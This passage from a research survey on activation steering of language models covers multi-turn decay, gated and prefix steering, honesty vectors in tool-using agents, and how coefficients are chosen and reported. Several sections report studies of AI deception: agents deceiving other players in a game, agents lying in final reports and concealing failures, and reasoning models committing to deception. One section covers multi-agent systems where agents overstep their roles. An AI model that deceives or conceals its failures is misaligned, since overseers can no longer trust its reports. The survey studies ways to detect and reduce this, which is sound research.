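At α = 1, the target is ordinary prompting. At α = 2, the target exaggerates the prompt's effect. For example, if the instruction raises a word's probability from 2% to 10%, the word gets a weight of 0.10² / 0.02 = 0.5 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

The researchers tested the adapter on Gemma-2-9B in conversations of 10 unrelated requests. They gave the concept only once, at the start, and kept every reply in the context. The adapter steered all tokens at α = 2. They compared it with a prompt in the first user message and with a fine-tuned model that received the concept at the start of its first reply. Two judge models scored concept expression from 0 to 2:

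| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Prompt in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

By turn 10, the prompt and the fine-tuned model had almost no effect compared with the unsteered model, which scored 0.16. The adapter's effect lasted longer, but its score fell by more than half. About half of that drop came between the first and second turns, so a two-turn test would have shown the decline.

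The decline seems to come from training the adapter only on single-turn examples. Harder requests late in the conversation don't explain it, because the adapter scored 0.65 points higher when it received the same requests one at a time. When the researchers put one to four unrelated earlier turns, of 200 to 700 tokens, before half of the training requests, the decline almost disappeared. The overall score, which combines concept expression, fluency and relevance to the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over all ten turns, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 without the added turns in training. The new training took 12 GPU-hours instead of about 4 and did not change the adapter's design.

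Steering can therefore work over ten turns if the method suits text deep in a conversation. A fixed honesty vector cannot adapt to such text, but an engineer could build the vector from activations recorded late in long episodes. That might help similarly, though the adapter experiment doesn't test it.

Prompting faded much faster here than in the 20-turn test. The two tests used different models, put the instruction in different places and followed it with different kinds of questions. Xenos and colleagues put it in the system prompt and asked follow-ups that depended on earlier replies, so a conversation about islands could easily stay on islands. In *DIAL*, each new request changed the subject. When *DIAL* repeated the prompt in every user message, it still scored 1.27 at turn 10, and 1.62 when combined with the adapter. Repeating an honesty instruction at each step of an agent episode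 would be a simple alternative to compare with steering.

### Honesty vectors in agent settings

No published experiment seems to have applied an honesty vector throughout a long tool-using episode and measured coherence or task success at each step. Two recent studies come close in different ways.

Casey and colleagues used a multi-agent game that lasts less than two minutes. Without steering, Qwen3.6-27B deceived the other agents in 86% of games. With StTP, it did so in 67% of games at α = 0, 35% at α = 12, 4% at α = 24 and 0% at α = 36.

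At intermediate steering strengths, the model sometimes behaved both deceptively and honestly within the same game. This happened in 24% of games at α = 12 and 29% at α = 24. The model often directed another agent towards the dangerous room and revealed the danger only later. Such a late warning may not help an agent that has already chosen its room. Neither a single answer nor an average over the whole game would show this change in behaviour.

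Casey and colleagues found no sign that steering impaired play. Every choice of room registered, every action ran, and no message or thought became repetitive. But they had limited the agent's private thoughts to 300 characters, roughly 50 words, so that it could keep up with the game. When they replayed recorded games without this limit, the thoughts became more repetitive as α increased. They acknowledge that the limit probably hid the problem in the main experiment. The same vector and coefficient could therefore seem harmless in an agent that writes brief notes but cause loops in one that reasons at length.

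In *The Agent Knew* (2026), researchers steered agents along an honesty direction only while the agents wrote their final reports. On 110 new reports, the share containing lies fell from 67% to 45%. Steering removed lies from 30 reports but introduced them in 11. Steering can therefore reduce lying even when it starts after the agent has finished its task, but the experiment didn't test whether steering the earlier steps would do harm.

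In a replication, steered reports were longer, averaging between 642 and 766 tokens, compared with 412 for the comparison reports. The researchers kept 80% of the reports steered towards honesty and 96% of those steered with a random vector, presumably because more of the honesty-steered reports failed a quality check. The honesty direction itself, and not just the disturbance from adding a vector, therefore seems to have made the text worse even within a single report. When the researchers steered all layers, strengths above α = 8 made the reports collapse.

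### How far chat turns are from agent steps

Replies total at most 6,000 tokens in a 20-turn conversation and about 5,000 in a five-turn honesty conversation, where each reply is limited to 1,024 tokens. An agent episode of 50 steps at 1,000 tokens per step is roughly ten times as long.

A chat model reads short messages from a cooperative user, while an agent reads files, logs and error messages that it must interpret exactly. Judges in chat experiments also score each reply for style or a trait, not for whether it advances a task. Repeating a paragraph may lower a chat score slightly, but an agent that repeats a tool call could send the same email twice.

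Extending the chat results to longer episodes takes a lot of guesswork. With the filtered vector, the share of fluent replies fell from 98% to 83% over 20 turns. If it kept falling by the same proportion per turn, it would be about 60% by turn 50. Repetition loops could speed up the decline, and fresh text from tool replies could slow it.

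## Steering fewer tokens, or only when needed

If steering does damage because it acts on thousands of tokens, steering fewer tokens should do less damage. An engineer can steer only at fixed points, such as the last token of the prompt, or use a gate that turns steering on only when it is needed. In experiments with vectors for refusal, personality traits and good working habits, both approaches often preserved more of the model's ability than steering every token did, with a similar level of control. Some steered agents even did better work than unsteered ones. There is less evidence on honesty steering, and it is less favourable.

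### One steered token in place of one prompt token

A model receives a prompt only once, yet the prompt can influence everything it writes afterwards. *One Token Can Be Enough* examines whether a single steered token can have the same influence. One extra prompt token adds one term to the weighted average that an attention head computes. Steering the last existing token can have exactly the same effect if that token takes over both roles. Let a₁ and V₁ be the last token's attention weight (before the weights are scaled to add up to 1) and its value, and let a₂ and V₂ be those of the extra prompt token. The steered token then needs

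a′ = a₁ + a₂

V′ = (a₁V₁ + a₂V₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

If the steered token has a weight of 1 and the prompt token has a weight of 3, the steered token must end up with a weight of 4 and a value that is one quarter its original value and three quarters the prompt token's. A single push can do both if some direction changes the steered token's key, and therefore its weight, without changing its value.

The match is exact for one attention head and one later token when all other activations stay fixed. The same push also works for some other later tokens. For the rest, the error grows at most in proportion to how far their queries are from the queries of the tokens where it works. Each additional prompt token or steered token tends to make the match harder to keep. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the measured error generally rose with the number of steered tokens. A steered model and a prompted one may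 still write different text, because small differences can accumulate over layers and words.

### Trading duration for strength

A stronger push at one token can partly replace weaker pushes at many. Suppose full steering adds λv at every token in a set S. To deliver about the same total through token j alone, the strength has to be

β = λ · (Σ aᵢ over S) / aⱼ

Token j needs twice the strength if it receives half of the attention on the steered tokens, and 128 times the strength if 128 tokens share that attention equally. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, the single-token strength given by this formula came closest, of those tried, to full steering of 128 tokens at λ = 0.1.

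The formula also implies that a single intervention, such as a one-time cache edit, loses influence over a long episode. The coefficient needed to match full steering keeps rising, but normalisation limits the effect of increasing it.

Matching full steering perfectly isn't always desirable, because it could also reproduce the side effects. The researchers therefore chose steering strengths by measuring behaviour.

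### Four models and five tasks

The behavioural tests used two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In three tasks, the model had to refuse harmful requests, write positively or write politely. In the other two, it had to end its solution to a mathematics problem with the answer in a box or in plain text. None of the five tasks involved honesty.

Prefix Steering starts at the last prompt token and stops after one or five tokens, while full steering starts at the same token and continues to the end of the answer. The researchers tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length, and picked the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy on general exam questions or mathematics.

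Steering only a few tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering all of them, and preserved more of the model's accuracy. Steering one token generally preserved the most accuracy, while steering five gave stronger control but somewhat lower accuracy. The same pattern appeared with COAST, a method that rotates each activation to a set angle from the steering direction without changing its length. On OLMo 3 7B, schedules that gradually faded the vector or adjusted its strength to the model's state sometimes gave more control, but did not consistently beat steering a short prefix on both control and accuracy.

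The candidate strengths are a factor of ten apart, which may favor the short interventions in the comparison. Full steering might have done much better at 0.3, which was not tested, than at 0.1 or 1. Prompting also did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering did better than prompting on refusals and on plain-text answers, which go against the models' habit of boxing mathematical results.

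The formatting tasks are the best evidence that brief steering can have a lasting effect. The model's answer still tended to follow the steered format after reasoning with a limit of 4,096 tokens, far above the roughly 300 tokens in Belitsky and colleagues' tests of a one-time cache edit. But the desired format is already fixed when the reasoning begins, whereas an agent's honest report depends on events that haven't happened yet.

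### A different strength for each token

Steering can also act on many tokens but concentrate on those where it matters. To find those tokens, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took an answer that a model had written under an instruction to be sycophantic, ran it through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations token by token. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and left them almost unchanged at others. The changes were largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have taken a different direction.

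Their method imitates this pattern with

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

where z is the steering direction. The term max(0, w·h + b) sets the strength for each token from its own activation, and it can be zero. Training adjusts z, w and b until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The training data include only answers in which the prompt worked and the text was coherent.

The researchers compared methods at equal coherence. These are trait scores at a coherence of 80, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with steering at one layer:

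| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, constant strength | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained vector, token-specific strength | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

On the Llama models, training the vector helped more than varying its strength from token to token, although varying the strength added another 10 to 12 points on all three models. When every layer was steered, varying the strength gave almost no advantage, and both trained methods scored above 96. This may be because later layers redistribute the effect of constant steering, making it resemble the effect of a prompt.

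The method has trouble with instructions that one direction can't represent. On formatting instructions for Gemma-2-9B, the best steering method succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte did not test an honesty vector. They did test sycophancy and hallucination, which are close to dishonesty, but their experiments increased these traits, so the results don't show whether the method would reduce them.

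### One push before each agent step

An agent writes many separate responses, so an engineer can steer it briefly at each step. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *REVEAL* by adding a vector once, at the last token before each response. The agent then writes its reasoning and tool call without further steering.

The vector comes from another model's experience. GPT-5.6-sol attempted each task four times, and the researchers replayed its successful and failed attempts through the smaller model they wanted to steer. At matched moments, they measured how far the activation moved from the end of the input to the response:

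r = ½[h(start of response) + h(end of response)] − h(end of input)

The steering direction is the average r from successful attempts minus the average from failed ones, scaled to length 1. It represents working well on a task rather than honesty.

The agents worked on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and on 500 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with tools available.

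| Model | Terminal-Bench, unsteered | Terminal-Bench, steered | HLE, unsteered | HLE, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30 of 89 | 35 of 89 | 18.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 18 of 89 | 23 of 89 | 22.4% | 25.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 89 | 9 of 89 | 7.8% | 12.0% |

A gain of five or six command-line tasks could be luck for any one model, but the steered agents did better in all six comparisons. The steered Qwen agent also made 28 tool calls per task instead of 48 and wrote less than half as many tokens, so there was no sign of the repetition loops seen in long steered conversations.

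These results show that steering need not lower an agent's performance, at least when the push is small and meant to improve the agent's work. Du and colleagues built the vector from attempts at the same collection of tasks they tested on, so the gains may shrink on new tasks. They report no comparison with a random vector. The push had a length of only 0.5, which would turn an activation of length 100 by about 0.3 degrees, far less than in most of the experiments where steering damaged a model's output.

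### Strength that follows the agent's state

In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a gate to stop agents from doing one another's jobs in ChatDev and MetaGPT. In these two systems, several copies of a model build software together in roles such as chief executive, programmer and code reviewer. For example, a reviewer sometimes rewrites the code instead of commenting on it, which wastes time and confuses the other agents.

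For each role, the steering vector is the average activation with the role's instructions minus the average without them. A logistic regression estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping its role, and the software adds

h′ = h + αpv

at every generated token. The researchers compared this continuous gate with an on/off gate, which steers at full strength when p reaches 0.5, and with fixed-coefficient steering. They tested ChatDev with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters and MetaGPT with a Llama model of 8 billion, each on 1,200 software tasks from a different dataset than the one used to build the vectors. Quality is the average of scores for completeness, whether the program runs and how well it fits the request.

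| Steering | Oversteps, ChatDev | Quality, ChatDev | Oversteps, MetaGPT | Quality, MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 987 | 0.755 | 423 | 0.685 |
| Fixed coefficient | 93 | 0.821 | 92 | 0.742 |
| On/off gate | 151 | 0.822 | 147 | 0.751 |
| Continuous gate | 132 | 0.838 | 114 | 0.761 |

In a direct comparison of fixed and gated steering on whole agent tasks, fixed-coefficient steering prevented the most oversteps because it doesn't rely on a detector, which can miss them. But it sometimes made agents that were already keeping to their roles produce meaningless text. The quality of the finished software was slightly lower than with the continuous gate, though still well above the unsteered level.

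The theory of weak steering offers one explanation for the continuous gate's advantage. If p is 0.1 on a harmless token, the continuous gate steers at a tenth of full strength, and damage that grows with the square of the strength is only a hundredth of what full steering would cause. If p is 0.4 on a token that needs steering, the continuous gate applies 40% of full strength, while the on/off gate applies none.

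Intervening during generation also saved time. In ChatDev, the continuous gate cut the average task time from 341 to 211 seconds. A judge model that checked each finished response and had the agent redo the bad ones also raised quality, but the average task took 461 seconds.

Yang and colleagues' vector, like the one in *REVEAL*, corrected a habit that made the agents' work worse. An honesty vector would not necessarily do this, so the results are evidence that agents can tolerate steering, but not that honesty steering would improve the agents' work.

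### Will a brief honesty push last?

A model can commit to a refusal with its first word but may not commit to deception until much later. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured when four reasoning models commit to deception. They used card games, sales talks and other situations in which deception is advantageous but nobody asks for it. They generated 50 continuations from the end of each selected sentence in a model's reasoning and counted how many ended in deception. They treated a rise of more than 30 percentage points in the share of deceptive continuations from one sentence to the next as a point of commitment.

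Only 16–58% of deceptive answers, depending on the model, contained such a jump. When a jump occurred, it came on average 57–67% of the way through the reasoning. Steering at the last prompt token would therefore act long before the decision it is meant to influence.

Merrill and Srivastava also steered a 7-billion-parameter model for 50 tokens, starting just before a known commitment point. The steering direction was the difference between honest and deceptive activations in 32 attention heads. Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, averaged over five situations with ten starting points each. They regard this as a lower limit on what stronger steering could do, because the model can commit to deception again once steering stops. The effect is still small given that steering began at nearly the ideal moment, which a live system would have to detect.

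Herbster and colleagues' results give some reason to hope that early steering can help, since their honesty vector lost most of its effect when they left the prompt unsteered. But they steered the prompt and the answer together and did not test steering the prompt alone. Applying the honesty vector once before each response, as in *REVEAL*, might maintain its effect through an episode while leaving most of the agent's tokens unsteered. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

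### When a gate misfires

A gate can miss a dishonest agent or steer an honest one, and Li and colleagues measured both errors in a tool-using agent with an honesty vector. Every task contained an obstacle, as in Guo and colleagues' tests of concealed failure. Half of the 500 test runs were deceptive without steering. The detector triggered steering in 264 runs:

| Runs without steering | Not flagged | Flagged, then honest | Flagged, then deceptive | Flagged, then invalid |
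|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 deceptive | 34 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| 250 honest | 202 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Overall, the share of honest runs rose from 50.0% to 71.6%, but 13 of the 48 honest runs that the gate flagged became deceptive when steered with the honesty vector.

This matters more where deception is rare. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 runs would be deceptive and the rates above stay the same. The gate would flag about 43 of those 50, and steering would make 24 of them honest. The gate would also flag about 182 honest runs, and steering would make 49 of them deceptive, so deception would increase. At these rates, steering reduces deception only if about a tenth or more of the runs would be deceptive without it. The true threshold may be lower because an agent that meets no obstacle has less to hide. Also, 13 runs are too few for a precise estimate. A stricter gate would flag fewer honest runs but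 miss more deceptive ones.

The detector also recognised deception late. Its AUROC was 51.2% after an agent's first step, no better than chance, and reached 80.0% only after ten steps. A gate like this can't reliably prevent deception early in an episode. Raising the steering coefficient from 2 to 2.5 reduced deception further but made more runs invalid. Li and colleagues report invalid runs, but not whether steered agents could still do ordinary work.

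A gate may work less well in a setting it was not trained on. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to spot commitment points in four situations and tested them in a fifth. Classifiers that used the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.65–0.71, and adding attention patterns raised the highest AUROC to 0.76. Classifiers that used only the words did little better than chance. At any threshold, such a detector would either miss many decisions to deceive or raise many false alarms.

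A gate calibrated on chat may be especially unreliable on tool output, since even ordinary answers from Llama can fall on the wrong side of Herbster and colleagues' honesty boundary. Nobody seems to have measured where directory listings or error logs fall. A gate that wrongly fired on 1% of tokens would steer 500 tokens unnecessarily in a 50,000-token episode. StTP worked in Casey and colleagues' game, but the agent there read short descriptions rather than long files and logs.

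## How studies choose and report steering coefficients

Every steering method needs a coefficient, whether it steers one token or thousands. Researchers use different units and selection rules, so a coefficient from one paper is a poor guide to the steering strength in another. Most of the rules come from studies that steer values, emotions or reasoning habits in single answers or conversations. Herbster and colleagues give the clearest example of choosing a coefficient for an honesty vector.

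### One push in four units

The length of the push that steering adds to an activation is the coefficient α times the length of one unit. Papers use at least four units:

- **The extracted vector.** The researchers in *Model vs. User* multiply the raw difference between two average activations by α. Góral and colleagues multiply a principal axis.
- **The gap between the two averages.** Herbster and colleagues use this unit for fixed-coefficient steering.
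- **The standard deviation along the steering direction.** Herbster and colleagues use this unit for steer-to-target-projection (StTP).
- **The length of the activation itself.** Vitenko and Xenos and colleagues scale each push to the token they are steering.

Those two units are the same if the extracted vector is an unscaled difference of means, because its length is the gap between the means, but they differ if the vector is a principal axis or a classifier's weight vector.

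Suppose a model's typical activation has length 100, and the average activations for honest and dishonest answers lie 10 apart along the steering direction. Activations for honest answers have a standard deviation of 2 along that direction, and the extracted vector is a principal axis of length 1.

| Unit of α | Length of one unit | α for a push of length 20 | Push at α = 1 | Push at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
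| Extracted vector | 1 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Gap between averages | 10 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Activation length | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 400 |

A push of length 20, at right angles to an activation of length 100, turns the activation by about 11 degrees, whether a paper reports the push as α = 20 or, in activation lengths, as α = 0.2. A coefficient of α = 4 in standard deviations is a weaker push than α = 1 in gaps, and a much weaker one than α = 1 in activation lengths.

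StTP moves each token to a target α standard deviations beyond the honest average, so the size of the push depends on where the token starts. If that average is at +5 in the invented model, α = 4 puts the target at 13, and a token at −5 moves by 18 while a token at −1 moves by 14. At α = 0, the token at −5 still moves by 10, to the honest average. This explains why Qwen3.6-27B deceived other agents less often at α = 0 than without steering in Casey and colleagues' game. With steer-to-mirror-projection, α multiplies twice the distance to the boundary. Herbster and colleagues' settings of 4 and 36 for Llama therefore don't mean that one method pushed nine times as hard as the other.

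Methods that vary their strength from token to token make α harder still to interpret. Heyman and Vandeputte multiply a global α by a number that a small network computes from each activation. The researchers in *Model vs. User* also tested an adaptive version of their method, with

α′ = α · σ(−h·v)

Since σ always lies between 0 and 1, the actual coefficient α′ is smaller than α. In one case at α = 4, fixed steering lowered coherence to 28.5, while the adaptive version scored 74.1. Some of that difference may come from the smaller coefficient.

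Papers would be easier to compare if they reported the length of each push divided by the length of the activation, with the average and range over the steered tokens, but their settings would still not be interchangeable. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scaled their pushes to be comparable across layers and measured how far they could steer before any sampled text degenerated. The limit was between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. Even within the Qwen3 family, Vitenko used pushes of 1 activation length for the smallest model, 0.75 for the two middle ones and 1.5 for the largest.

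### Five rules applied to one sweep

A sweep runs the same test at several coefficients, and a selection rule picks one of them. This invented sweep for an honesty vector shows how much the choice of rule matters:

| α | Honesty | Coherence | Relevance | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 95 | 96 | 82% |
| 1 | 36 | 95 | 96 | 82% |
| 2 | 50 | 94 | 95 | 81% |
| 3 | 66 | 92 | 90 | 78% |
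| 4 | 76 | 88 | 82 | 70% |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 58% |
| 6 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 35% |

Suppose the test is large enough to detect a 20-point rise in honesty but not a 6-point rise. Rules modelled on those in the literature would then select these settings:

| Rule | Chosen α | Honesty | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest α with a significant effect | 2 | 50 | 81% |
| Most honesty within 2 points of unsteered accuracy | 2 | 50 | 81% |
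| Most honesty with coherence and relevance of at least 85 | 3 | 66 | 78% |
| Most honesty with coherence of at least 90% of baseline | 4 | 76 | 70% |
| Coherence of exactly 80 | 5 | 80 | 58% |

A reader who saw only the chosen row could conclude that honesty costs one point of accuracy or 24.

Herbster and colleagues' 90% rule tends to favor settings that score near the floor, because honesty usually rises with steering strength until the text gets worse. Their baseline was 95, so the floor was 85.5, and the three settings they chose for Llama scored between 87 and 89. An average can also hide rare collapses. If 92% of answers scored 95 and the other 8% were gibberish that scored zero, the average would be 87.4 and the setting would pass. An agent that wrote gibberish at 8% of its steps would have only a 1.5% chance of completing 50 steps without writing any.

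For personality traits and emotions, Xenos and colleagues required both fluency and adherence to the prompt to exceed 85%. Measuring adherence is useful because a fluent answer can ignore the question. Their method still performed best at the other thresholds they checked, so its lead did not depend on the choice of 85%.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at a coherence of 80, using a binary search to find each method's coefficient. The search tests the midpoint between a coefficient that is too weak and one that is too strong, keeps the half that contains the target, and repeats. Six rounds narrow a range of 10 to about 0.16. The comparison is fair as long as coherence falls steadily as α rises. The target of 80 is only for comparing methods, and an agent might need much higher coherence.

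Vitenko's rule is closest to what an agent needs because it limits the loss in task performance directly. For a vector that shortens reasoning, Vitenko chose the setting that used the fewest tokens among those with an estimated accuracy loss of at most 2 points on practice questions, most of which were school problems. With the same setting, the loss exceeded 2 points on MATH-500 and on competition problems. Much of this is probably because these problems are harder, but the rule also tends to select settings whose loss was underestimated by chance.

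For the final tests, Vitenko used a stricter standard that required the whole 95% interval for the change in accuracy to lie above −2 points. The vector met it on GSM8K but not on the harder sets. An engineer who uses such a tolerance should apply it to the whole interval and measure the change on practice tasks as hard and as long as the agent's real work.

### A significant effect in broken text

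*Model vs. User* shows how choosing the smallest coefficient that works can go wrong. The researchers steered three models towards values in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. For each model, they tried three coefficients and chose the smallest one that significantly changed the model's values beyond the user's own influence. They used that coefficient for every value and for both the fixed and adaptive methods.

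For Llama-3.1-8B, the rule selected α = 4, even though coherence fell from 90.3 at α = 3 to 28.5 at α = 4 when the model and the user both favoured security. This was possible because the rule required an effect on values but not readable output. Raising α from 4 to 5 barely strengthened the effect, from −0.33 to −0.35 on the researchers' scale, where negative scores favour security.

Text steered towards self-direction, the opposite value, stayed coherent at the same coefficient, so the loss of coherence depended on the direction of steering. With Qwen3-14B, steering towards security reduced coherence to 45.7 even at the lowest coefficient tested, 2.

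The researchers also measured how much the model's values fluctuated between turns. Fixed steering on Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest fluctuation in exactly the four conditions where its text had collapsed, scoring 0.13 to 0.20 where the other methods scored 0.39 to 0.77. A model that repeats the same sentence has very consistent values, so researchers studying honesty over many steps could mistake repetition for lasting honesty.

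The researchers call their choice a convention, not an optimum, and they publish the full sweep, so readers can see the problem. The rule also depends on sample size. With more conversations, smaller effects become significant, so the rule selects a lower coefficient for the same model.

### The best coefficient for each item

Some bias comes from choosing a coefficient after seeing the results. In the extreme case, a researcher runs every test question at several coefficients and counts the best answer. Suppose a vector does nothing and the model answers honestly 30% of the time at any setting. If the answers at five coefficients are independent, at least one will be honest for

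1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

of the questions. A useless vector would seem to raise honesty from 30% to 83%. Real answers to the same question are correlated, so the bias would be smaller, but giving the unsteered model five attempts would reveal it. An agent also can't use such a rule in practice, because nobody knows which coefficient was best until the answer has been checked.

Choosing one coefficient for the whole test causes a milder form of the bias. With 100 questions and a true rate of 30%, each measured rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The best of five independent measurements will be about 5 points too high on average. Searching 80 layers with five coefficients each gives 400 settings. The best result would be about 14 points too high if the measurements were independent, but neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real bias would be smaller.

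Herbster and colleagues' honesty scores for Llama are probably slightly inflated, because they come from the same sweep that selected the settings. The gain over the unsteered model is too large for chance to explain most of it. Their MASK results are less prone to this inflation, because they ran that benchmark at settings they had already chosen.

Xenos and colleagues used cross-validation to tune their method separately for each concept. They divided the evaluation prompts into three parts, chose settings on some of the prompts at a time, and took a majority vote. This reduces the effect of chance, although every prompt can still influence the final choice. On AxBench, a benchmark of everyday concepts scored from 0 to 2, their method scored 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B with two of its settings fixed for all concepts and 0.78 with those settings tuned for each one. Tuning per concept is reasonable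 if an engineer will deploy only one vector, such as one for honesty, but tuning per prompt or per task is reasonable only if the system can make the same choice before it sees the outcome.

### One coefficient fixed before the stress tests

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose one coefficient per method in advance, arguing that engineers are unlikely to recalibrate for every new prompt format. They measure the average probability that the steered model gives to the target answer on calibration questions kept separate from all the tests, and select the coefficient with the best result across several datasets. If two coefficients do about equally well, they prefer the one whose neighbours also do well, since an isolated peak may be a fluke.

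They then apply three pass-or-fail tests, called gates, without changing the coefficient:

1. Steering must produce a high enough score on ordinary questions, improve on the unsteered model and have a stable effect.
2. Accuracy on general exam questions must not fall too far.
3. The steered model must keep enough of its score under the worst of several changes to the prompt, such as a new role, a different template or encoding in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits.

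The benchmark's main comparison tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses a difference of means, and inference-time intervention (ITI) on four older models, with refusal as the target behaviour. All eight combinations of method and model failed the first gate. Only CAA passed the exam gate, and it did so on every model, but it passed the robustness gate only on Gemma-7B. ITI failed the robustness gate on every model.

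| Model and method | Target probability, unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Llama-2-13B, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 75% |
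| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 72% |

Steering raised the target probability in all eight cases, so failing the first gate means only that the effect missed at least one of the gate's three conditions.

The robustness results are less convincing. When the questions were encoded in Base64, every combination scored near 0.5, about what guessing between two answers would give. Models this small and this old probably could not read the encoded questions, with or without steering. The share of its original score that each combination kept therefore depends mostly on how high that score was, and the only combination that passed had the lowest original score. Subtracting the unsteered model's score on the same encoded questions would show how much of the steering effect survived.

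Role prompts provide better evidence because they leave the questions readable. With the coefficient fixed, a role prompt raised CAA's refusal score on Llama-2-13B from 0.75 to 0.86. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered CAA's score on a hallucination test from 0.78 to 0.67. The same coefficient can therefore have a stronger or weaker effect when the surrounding text changes, which fits the shifts Pinto found between chat and a tool-using agent.

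Ding and colleagues chose their coefficients only for how well they controlled the model's behavior, without requiring a minimum exam accuracy, so a weaker setting might have let ITI pass the second gate. Their tests were also multiple-choice, so they couldn't detect repetition or incoherent writing. Fixing the coefficient in advance is still the right way to run a final test, but a full sweep of coefficients is needed to show whether a failure comes from the vector or from the chosen strength.

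### Predicting side effects before a run

Testing many coefficients over long agent episodes takes a lot of compute, so a way to predict the side effects with less compute would be useful. Ong and colleagues tested whether this is possible. They steered 47 to 52 behaviours in each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and had a judge model score 67 behaviours from 1 to 4 in single answers, using about 128,000 answers per model.

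Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full usable range of coefficients, and most of the changes grew roughly linearly with α. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. An honesty vector might well make answers longer, since a full disclosure is usually longer than a deflection, and an agent would then generate extra tokens at every step.

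Side effects were not always symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict this asymmetry. At best, similarity explained 23% of the variation in side effects.

To forecast them, Ong and colleagues used only text written without steering. They trained a matrix W to predict an activation a few layers above the steered layer, and a probe r for each behaviour that estimates its score from that later activation. The predicted side effect of a steering vector v on that behaviour is

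(Wv) · r

The number's sign shows whether steering is predicted to strengthen the behaviour (positive) or weaken it (negative). For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68–78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50–58% of the time, and plain vector similarity was right 66–75% of the time. The method's advantage over similarity was too small to be clear in any one model. Overall, the method ranked side effects better than similarity did, but its correlation with the measured ranking was only 0.35 to 0.39 for new vectors.

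The forecast was also worse than a simple list of the behaviours that usually change most under steering at finding the largest effects. Compiling that list requires the compute-heavy measurements that a forecast is supposed to avoid.

The side effects of steering are therefore only partly predictable before a run. An engineer could use the forecast to decide which behaviours to check first under a new honesty vector, but not to choose the vector's coefficient, because the forecast doesn't predict calibrated effect sizes. Ong and colleagues ran the steered model to find the point where its text degenerates, and they did not test tool use. Pinto tried to predict how a coefficient would shift in an agent, but the prediction failed on a new model.

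### What an agent study should report

An agent study can avoid most of these problems by reporting the following:

- **The unit, layer and token positions.** The length of the push relative to the activation makes α interpretable, but a reader also needs to know where it acts. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the response instead of all tokens, fixed-coefficient steering lost most of its effect on honesty.
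- **The full sweep in the agent setting, including zero.** Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, show why single answers are not enough. For an art installation, they steered a 3-billion-parameter model between calm and stormy prose while it continued its own text. They chose layers and coefficients from single passages and filtered out incoherent settings. In runs of 529 passages, a judge still marked 65% of the passages as degenerate with ordinary steering, compared with 50% without any.
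- **Random vectors of the same length, at every strength.** When Vitenko edited single activations to make a model doubt or continue, strong control edits suppressed doubt too. Only at a quarter of the activation's length could the test separate the meaning of an edit from the disturbance it caused.
- **Whether the software keeps or re-encodes the cache, and which activations the researchers measure.** In *Model vs. User*, the researchers re-encoded each conversation without steering before they estimated the model's values. If they had used the steered activations, the added vector could have raised the score by itself.
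- **Scores for each step.** In *Model vs. User*, a system prompt that favoured self-direction gave Qwen3-14B a score of 2.10 in the first turn when the user favoured security. From the second turn on, the score was between about 0.1 and 0.4. The ten-turn average was still positive and hid the drop.
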